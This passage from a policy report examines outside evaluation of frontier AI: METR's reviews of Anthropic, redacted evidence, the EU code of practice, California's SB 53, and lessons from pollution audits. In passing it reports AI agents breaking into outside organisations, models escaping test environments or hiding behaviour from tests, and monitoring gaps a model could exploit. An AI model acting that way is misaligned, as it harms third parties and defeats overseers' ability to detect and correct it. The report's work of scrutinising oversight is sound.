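The reason METR agreed matters because a model's limited ability keeps it safe only temporarily. A good monitoring system may still work on the next model, but an argument that the current model isn't capable enough has to be made again for each release. The review appeared more than three months after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. A reader who remembered only that METR agreed the risk was low might have applied that verdict to Mythos 5.1, which the review didn't cover.

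METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a reassuring test result is informative only if the result would probably have been different had the risk been higher.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the prior chance that a model is dangerously misaligned be 10%, and let a safe model produce a reassuring assessment 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would produce one only 5% of the time, the chance of danger after a reassuring assessment is:

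(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

If a dangerous model would produce one 60% of the time, because it hides its behaviour or the tests look in the wrong places, the chance falls only to:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 6.9%

The company would publish the same reassuring result whether the model was safe or the assessment had missed a problem. To tell which, a reader needs to know how well the assessment would catch a bad model, which was the subject of METR's complaint.

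Anthropic's internal report included examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit them, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help a person or a model evade it. But the omission made the public version more reassuring than the internal one, and only someone who had read both could have noticed.

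METR published this criticism even though Anthropic could have stopped it, which counts in favour of both. But one published review is little evidence that a veto is safe. If a company can veto reviews, the public sees only those the company was willing to accept, so the new terms are better even if Anthropic never used its old veto.

### What a reader can check when the evidence is missing

The November assessment, which tested the new terms, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access than in October, but Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence.

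Anthropic had described its power to redact as narrow, but METR says that for this assessment it covered "any non-public information", which isn't narrow. Anthropic limited this power by letting METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but how much of the evidence was redacted depended mostly on Anthropic's restraint.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and shows what a public summary can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied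 a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would be equally accurate for a factor of 1.3, and a reader deciding whether to worry would treat 1.3 and 1.97 very differently. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

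Outsiders can't check the 1.97 because the figures behind it are private. They can still use the redaction statement to judge how far the published evidence supports the verdict. After the October review, readers knew that Anthropic had cut nothing from METR's text, and after the Frontier Risk Report, they knew that any unmarked cuts weren't important to the conclusions. In November they learned that the cuts were important, but METR added a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so anyone who disputes its conclusion at least knows which evidence to ask Anthropic for.

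The statement can't show whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR reports that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

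Cotra, who works at METR, had set a higher standard in September. Under that standard, outside scientists would generally still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to read a report and form their own view on the difficult scientific questions. They could also judge the evaluators, because a lazy or overly friendly one would have to show its work. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, although it published its methods without its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of it, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

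Anthropic could let a second organisation read the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. The evidence would stay private, but readers could see whether the two teams agreed. Anthropic could also release the material once it no longer helps competitors. The field moves so fast that this might take less than a year for much of it.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. Its distinction between access and evidence fits METR's experience at Anthropic well.

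In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research posed very little risk. Part of that case was a survey of staff who used the model. Better access let METR study the survey and find its flaws, but METR still learned little from it about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

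METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field, neither of which required working inside Anthropic.

When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Tests by embedded evaluators will often be hard to repeat, because few outsiders can use the internal Anthropic systems they depend on.

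The slogan can mislead if companies use it to justify giving evaluators less access. In the October review, METR formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring only because it saw examples that weren't public, which outside experts could not have found however skilled they were. Read sensibly, the slogan means that a company should get credit for making claims its evaluators could have refuted and for letting them publish enough that others could refute the evaluators' own claims, with little credit for how many evaluators it admits or how many weeks they stay.

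### Evaluators who need their hosts

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for the job, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

The complaint about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it. METR could embarrass Anthropic by saying publicly what had happened, but it would still lose its access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are there by law, so a bank can't send them home for writing a critical report.

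Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face much stricter rules. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and doubts that METR's staff could meet that standard. The job talks with Anthropic that Bak-Coleman found in METR's disclosures support the same concern.

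METR's published work is the best evidence that it wasn't trying to please Anthropic. METR called the company's report "far from adequate", pointed out a miscounted survey answer, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. These criticisms were public, specific and embarrassing, and Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access five months after its critical May review.

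In the reviews of May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or evidence but agreed that the risk was low or very low. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but the same pattern would appear if evaluators felt free to criticise Anthropic's argument but were reluctant to reject its conclusion. METR came closest to disagreeing directly in November, when it found that Anthropic may have crossed its warning threshold. The arrangement's independence will be much clearer when METR concludes that a risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead anyway.

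The need for access can put pressure on an evaluator, just as money can. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, but it hopes for deeper access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. An evaluator whose work depends on seeing unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that have them. Admitting several evaluators reduces the damage if one becomes too friendly with the company, but only if they examine some of the same things, and OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different task.

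The staffing complaint is the easiest to address. Six people can't follow everything a company the size of Anthropic does, but they can choose what to investigate. If the company's employees don't know which records the evaluators will request next, even a small team can make it risky to hide something. This works only while the evaluators choose what to investigate, which METR can do more freely at Anthropic than Transluce can at OpenAI.

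The main issues in the arrangements at both companies are how much access evaluators get and who controls the report. Anthropic gives METR more access than OpenAI gives its evaluators, but has already used its right to redact most of the evidence that mattered. Outsiders can check the published terms and read the evaluators' conclusions, but they largely cannot see the evidence behind the most important conclusions.

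## The European code of practice and California's transparency law

No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's staff in its offices, and most of the promises companies have made since 2023 are also voluntary. The European Union and California have each backed some of them with law. The EU focuses on what a regulator can find out, while California focuses on what a company must publish.

### An optional code for compulsory duties

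The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to explain how to do this, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few developers whose models carry "systemic risk", which includes risks from weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control.

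Signing the code is optional, but the duties under the Act apply either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it by other means, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

The code states that following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory that breaks the code hasn't necessarily broken the Act either, but it has lost its easiest way to show compliance.

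In April 2026, the Commission's list had 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Under the September accord, Meta later promised the White House that it would use an outside auditor, but in Europe it can still choose how to prove compliance.

### When a company needs an outside evaluator

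Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory to the code must carry out a full risk assessment and have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to its own testing. This requirement is much firmer than the Seoul commitments.

The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. AEF-1's independence clause rules out only control by the developer, and an evaluator can depend on a company's money without being controlled by it. The company still chooses the evaluator, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

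Under one of two exceptions, a company doesn't need an outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, no higher scores on light benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and no known change that would materially raise the risk. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe", but the code doesn't require proof, since the company makes the comparison itself.

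This exception suits minor updates and would be hard to use for a model that is clearly stronger than its predecessors. Its weak point is that any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference model if the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to doubt its safety, even if no outsider ever tested it.

The other exception covers a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. If it finds nobody, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though the code has no rule for how much weight to give it. Evaluators are scarce, so a small developer might need this exception, but a large one would struggle to justify it to the AI Office when METR and Apollo Research are already working with its competitors.

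Neither exception covers a model that a company calls "experimental". If the code had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to argue that letting anyone use the model for free didn't place it on the market.

### What counts as enough access

Under the code, outside evaluators are to receive "adequate access" to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice.

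The code's glossary defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these three standards. On that reading, anything from sending the model questions to examining its internals could be appropriate.

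The glossary also defines best practice as the method that developers of such models accept among themselves as best. If they all gave evaluators a week and an ordinary account, they could call that best practice.

Other passages make such an argument harder to defend. The code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which it defines as going beyond best practice, and to at least match what a relevant attacker could get out of the model. It also lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

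Suppose Larkfield signs the code and gives an evaluator five working days with the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests. Under the Seoul commitments, Larkfield would decide whether this was appropriate. Under the code, the AI Office can object that five days is a quarter of the suggested 20, and that the evaluator had no means of removing the refusals, as a serious attacker would try to do. Larkfield could answer that its test was simple and that the code gives 20 days only as an example. The code's wording is still vague, but Larkfield no longer makes the final decision about what it means.

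The drafters had a reason to avoid fixed rules. Access that is sufficient for today's models may be useless for next year's, and the code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose because the field moves so fast. But they did suggest a number of days, and they could have been as specific about access, for instance by requiring a helpful-only version of the model for every test of weapons-related abilities.

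The AI Office is still working on these details. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

### What the regulator and the public receive

Signatories promise the AI Office far more than they promise the public.

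| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, elicitation and any human comparison | A high-level description, if necessary |
| Examples from tests | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing required |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, subject to confidentiality | Nothing required |
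| Reason for having no outside evaluator | Required | Nothing required |
| Deadline for the model report | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the Office accepts its good faith | None |

The regulator's version would answer most of what STREAM asks about a test. Only national security law can justify redacting it.

The random samples are useful because they limit the company's power to choose flattering examples, but five is very few. If 1% of a test's transcripts showed a serious problem, the chance of seeing at least one in five samples would be:

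1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

With 300 samples, the chance would be about 95%. The AI Office can request a "sufficiently large number" of samples, so how much it learns depends on whether it makes that request.

Signatories publish their summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they don't have to mark what they removed. A signatory could therefore send the AI Office an evaluator's highly critical report and publish a page that doesn't mention the evaluator.

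The code's rules for the period after release are better for the public. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. They still decide which evaluators to admit, but have to publish their selection criteria. If signatories keep this promise, outsiders could repeat some of the tests for dangerous capabilities that no customer can run today.

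### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

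Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that these first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office has also launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers.

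Over the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* summarises a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026). METR can only say publicly that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, while the AI Office can follow up with an evaluation or a fine.

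The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the regulator could ask whether a company had tested the model it sells, but might be unable to regulate how safely it ran the tests. Signatories to the code accept that risk management covers development before a model reaches the market, so they may have promised more than the Commission can enforce.

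In September, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

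In an open letter, three European civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Less than four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but they make a good point about capacity, because even an unredacted report is only the company's account until someone tests its claims.

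### California's duty to publish

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

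A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of using models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Failing to justify such a change, which was the complaint about Google DeepMind's and xAI's 2025 revisions, is now a violation.

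The company must also publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report.

These rules would have settled much of the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute if the model was above the computing threshold. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with an exception for development and evaluation, so a free "experimental" release to the public counts as deployment, and a report published 22 days later would have been late.

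OpenAI couldn't exempt a model like GPT-4.1 from SB 53 by pointing to stronger ones either, because the law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, not on how they rank. Outsiders usually don't know how much a company used, so they may not know whether a particular model is covered. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the law's definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

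Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. If Larkfield announced that outsiders had tested a model for 20 days when they had tested it for two, it would probably break the law. A vaguer claim, such as that its testing was "rigorous", would carry much less legal risk.

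The state doesn't publish everything it receives. Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A company that tested a model under such a contract with the National Security Agency might therefore be neither able nor required to publish what the agency found.

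### Companies still write their own promises

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but leaves the company to write most of them. The company's framework must describe its approach to outside assessment, but "we use third parties where appropriate" would arguably meet that requirement.

The law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose Larkfield promises 20 days of outside testing and a competitor promises only to "consider" it. If both give evaluators 10 days, only Larkfield has broken its framework and risks a penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, and that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify.

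California requires companies to publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists can compare them, and quietly replacing "would" with "may" is now risky if the change is material. Companies that also sign the European code must use measurable risk levels. But California's law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the tests.

The penalty is also small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If Larkfield had annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would be $300 million. A court judgment that the company had misled the public about safety might hurt it more than the fine.

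### Employees as a source of evidence

Outsiders who read only published documents will rarely learn that a company skipped a test, but an employee might know. SB 53 forbids companies to silence or punish staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

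Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, though not with a director whom the report accuses. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

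Whistleblowers protected by California's transparency law could supply evidence that their company didn't select, which published frameworks and system cards can't do. But the new protection is narrow. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, and engineers outside the risk team have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. The new protection probably doesn't cover METR's staff at Anthropic either, because they aren't Anthropic's employees.

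### A company under both

| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, with two exceptions | Not required |
| Safety framework | Full text to the regulator, a summary to the public if necessary | Published, with explained redactions |
| Results for each model | Detailed report to the regulator | Public summary by the day of deployment |
| Departures from the framework | Recorded at least yearly, with reasons | Subject to a penalty |

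The code requires an outside check, though little of it becomes public. The California law doesn't require a check but does require publication, so a company covered by both has to do more than either requires alone. If Larkfield hired an evaluator because the code required it, the California law would require the company to publish how far that evaluator was involved.

Larkfield still wouldn't have to publish the evaluator's report. If it announced that two outside organisations had tested its model but left out that both considered it dangerous, the statement might well be misleading under California law. The Attorney General would first have to find out about the omission. The AI Office would probably have the reports but has to treat them as confidential, so California might depend on a whistleblower or the evaluators for that information.

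The main questions about the European code are how much access evaluators get and who may read their findings. For SB 53, they are whether the company's own text is precise enough for a violation to be identified and whether anyone outside the company has checked its published results.

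## Whether outside evaluation changes what companies do

The European AI Office can fine a company that ignores a serious problem, but most outside evaluators can only publish their findings. In November 2026, four researchers published a count of how often companies had visibly acted on such findings. The count can't show what would make companies act more often. The best evidence on that comes from older industries, particularly from pollution auditors in India and chemical companies in the United States.

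### What became of 179 findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse. Each came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own public frameworks. The last condition is fair because the companies named the hazards themselves. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on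 the public record.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

A hypothetical finding shows how strict this is. Suppose a government institute reports that a simple jailbreak got Larkfield's latest model to give useful help with a nerve agent in 30 of 100 attempts. The finding is adverse because it names the model, is based on a test and concerns chemical weapons, which safety frameworks cover. (A general warning that jailbreaks are getting easier would not count, because it names no model.) If the finding also meets the criteria for significant risk, the result depends on what Larkfield does and what it writes about it.

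| What Larkfield does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Thanks the institute and promises to take the finding seriously | No, there is no mitigation |
| Adds a filter and tells nobody | No, the fix isn't public |
| Mentions "improved safeguards" in its next system card | No, this is neither specific nor attributed |
| Announces a filter for nerve-agent questions without mentioning the institute | No, the fix isn't attributed |
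| Announces the filter and credits the institute's report | Yes, if the filter is proportionate |

"Proportionate" leaves some room for judgement. If the filter blocked only the institute's exact wording, an attacker could rephrase the question, so a strict coder might judge the filter not proportionate. Two careful people could disagree about such a case, as Wang and colleagues' scorers did about a quarter of the time.

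### Fixes that nobody announced

This result doesn't show that AI companies ignore 86% of serious findings, because the study gives the same score to a company that quietly fixes a problem and one that does nothing. Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about a fix. A detailed description of a new filter helps people get around it, and a company that expects a lawsuit may not want to put in writing that its model was dangerous.

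Brundage and colleagues write that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that some analyses suggest reporting quality has declined. A company that doesn't name its evaluators is unlikely to credit one of them with a particular fix.

Companies also had little time to respond to the newest findings, because the researchers published in November 2026 and included reports from that August. A company may have replaced the model in the meantime, which can remove a problem without anyone recording a response.

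A company can credit a report for a fix it had already planned, so the 25 findings with a documented response aren't a firm minimum either. The sample also leaves out anything that never became public. This includes any finding OpenAI blocked under its older contracts, which let it approve what testers published, and any problem that a company fixed before release and the evaluator never wrote up. The real share of serious findings that companies acted on could be far above 14%, but nobody outside the companies knows how far.

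The researchers' conclusion is more cautious than the headline number: there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. Publicly verifiable responses are the right thing to measure when asking whether a company kept its word, though they don't show whether evaluations make AI safer. If Larkfield promises to act on evaluators' findings but fixes a problem without disclosing it, outsiders can't tell that it fixed anything, and Larkfield gets no credit for the work.

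Leaving a record also takes little effort, as OpenAI showed when it published its responses to the outside review of gpt-oss. Larkfield could write that it added a safeguard on 3 March because of the institute's second finding, without describing the safeguard.

It would be better still for the institute to repeat its attack on the new version and publish the result, because the Belfer Center count includes documented fixes that may not work.

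Governments did even less in response to the findings. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. For most of the period, though, few governments had binding powers over frontier models. The European Commission's powers took effect only in the last month the study covers.

Some critics think evaluations do more harm than good. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer who has worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the theory of how evaluations lead to change is broken, and that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. The Belfer numbers are consistent with the first complaint. The second also has some force, because if outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone acts, every inconclusive test favours release. But only a rule could put the burden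 back on the companies, and abolishing evaluations wouldn't create one. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that the rules around an audit matter a great deal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The system had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

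Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They assigned factories at random to new rules or to the old ones for two years, which left 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old. The new rules had four parts:

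- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

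Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to repeat auditors' readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% as only just within it. The repeat readings showed that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

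Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change didn't come from finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings were there.

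The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is the typical spread between readings). The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the biggest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten.

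Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, surprise checks would be a weak incentive, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. They also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

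### Chemical companies without inspectors

American chemical companies tried to police themselves without outside auditors. Their reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

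The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could have complied by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but never had.

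King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

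Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. This could mean they had the most to learn, but the programme may also have helped them hide their poor performance. King and Lenox describe how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies harder to tell apart. They found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement.

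This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because companies chose whether to join. The researchers tried to correct for lasting differences between companies, but couldn't correct for everything. They also measured only toxic emissions, while the programme covered other things, such as emergency planning. In a later overview, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) treats the underlying problems as general: poor performers join to look respectable, members shirk, and companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it.

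Responsible Care had no third-party certification before 2002, and King and Lenox's data end in 1996. Their result therefore covers only self-assessment and can't show whether adding outside certifiers was enough to fix the programme. The Gujarat auditors were also certified outsiders, but that alone didn't make them honest.

The White House accord is still uncomfortably similar to Responsible Care. Companies promise to set up internal teams and "robust" controls, but not to achieve particular results. However, the accord does require an outside auditor, which Responsible Care did not in its first decade.

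### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably carries over best to AI. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more honestly once someone other than the audited companies chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. Readers should therefore care more about the terms an evaluator works under than about its character, although critics of AI evaluators often focus on the people, such as their friendships with company staff. The gains might be smaller in AI, since there is no sign that evaluators make up their results, and METR harshly criticised Anthropic's risk report even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

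The rechecks carry over less well to AI evaluation. A reading of boiler smoke has a unit, a legal limit and a standard instrument, so two technicians at the same chimney should get roughly the same number. But there is no agreed unit for how much a model could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum has complained about the lack of technical standards, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that people often cite results side by side even though different methods make them incomparable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

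Paying AI evaluators for agreeing with the recheck, as in Gujarat, would also be a mistake. As Barnett and Thiergart describe, tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so two teams using the same weak methods could both miss a danger and still collect the bonus.

Surprise checks on a company's conduct, such as whether its monitoring was running on a given day, could work almost as they did in Gujarat. Model tests can also come close to being a surprise. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company can't prepare its model for those particular questions.

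Random checks would have to be more frequent in AI, however, because there is less to check. An auditor in Gujarat who invented ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would escape every check about one time in nine:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

Someone who misreported three model assessments in a year would escape about half the time:

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

To bring that back down to one in nine, somebody would have to recheck about half of all assessments, which is difficult when each one takes weeks and few people are qualified.

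The biggest difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could shut factories down after a bad report, which gave them a reason to clean up, while a voluntary promise carries no such threat. Better evaluators might therefore produce more honest reports that companies still ignore. The Belfer Center researchers reached a similar view by comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

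Other industries have not fully solved this problem. Duflo and colleagues report that in the audit markets they discuss, including financial accounting, the company chooses and pays its auditor. In 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* claims nearly the opposite, that every other high-stakes industry solved the problem by taking measurement out of the companies' hands.

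Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits will be compulsory, unlike those in the White House accord. But if "commission" means that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Illinois will start with the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

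### A common fund for evaluators

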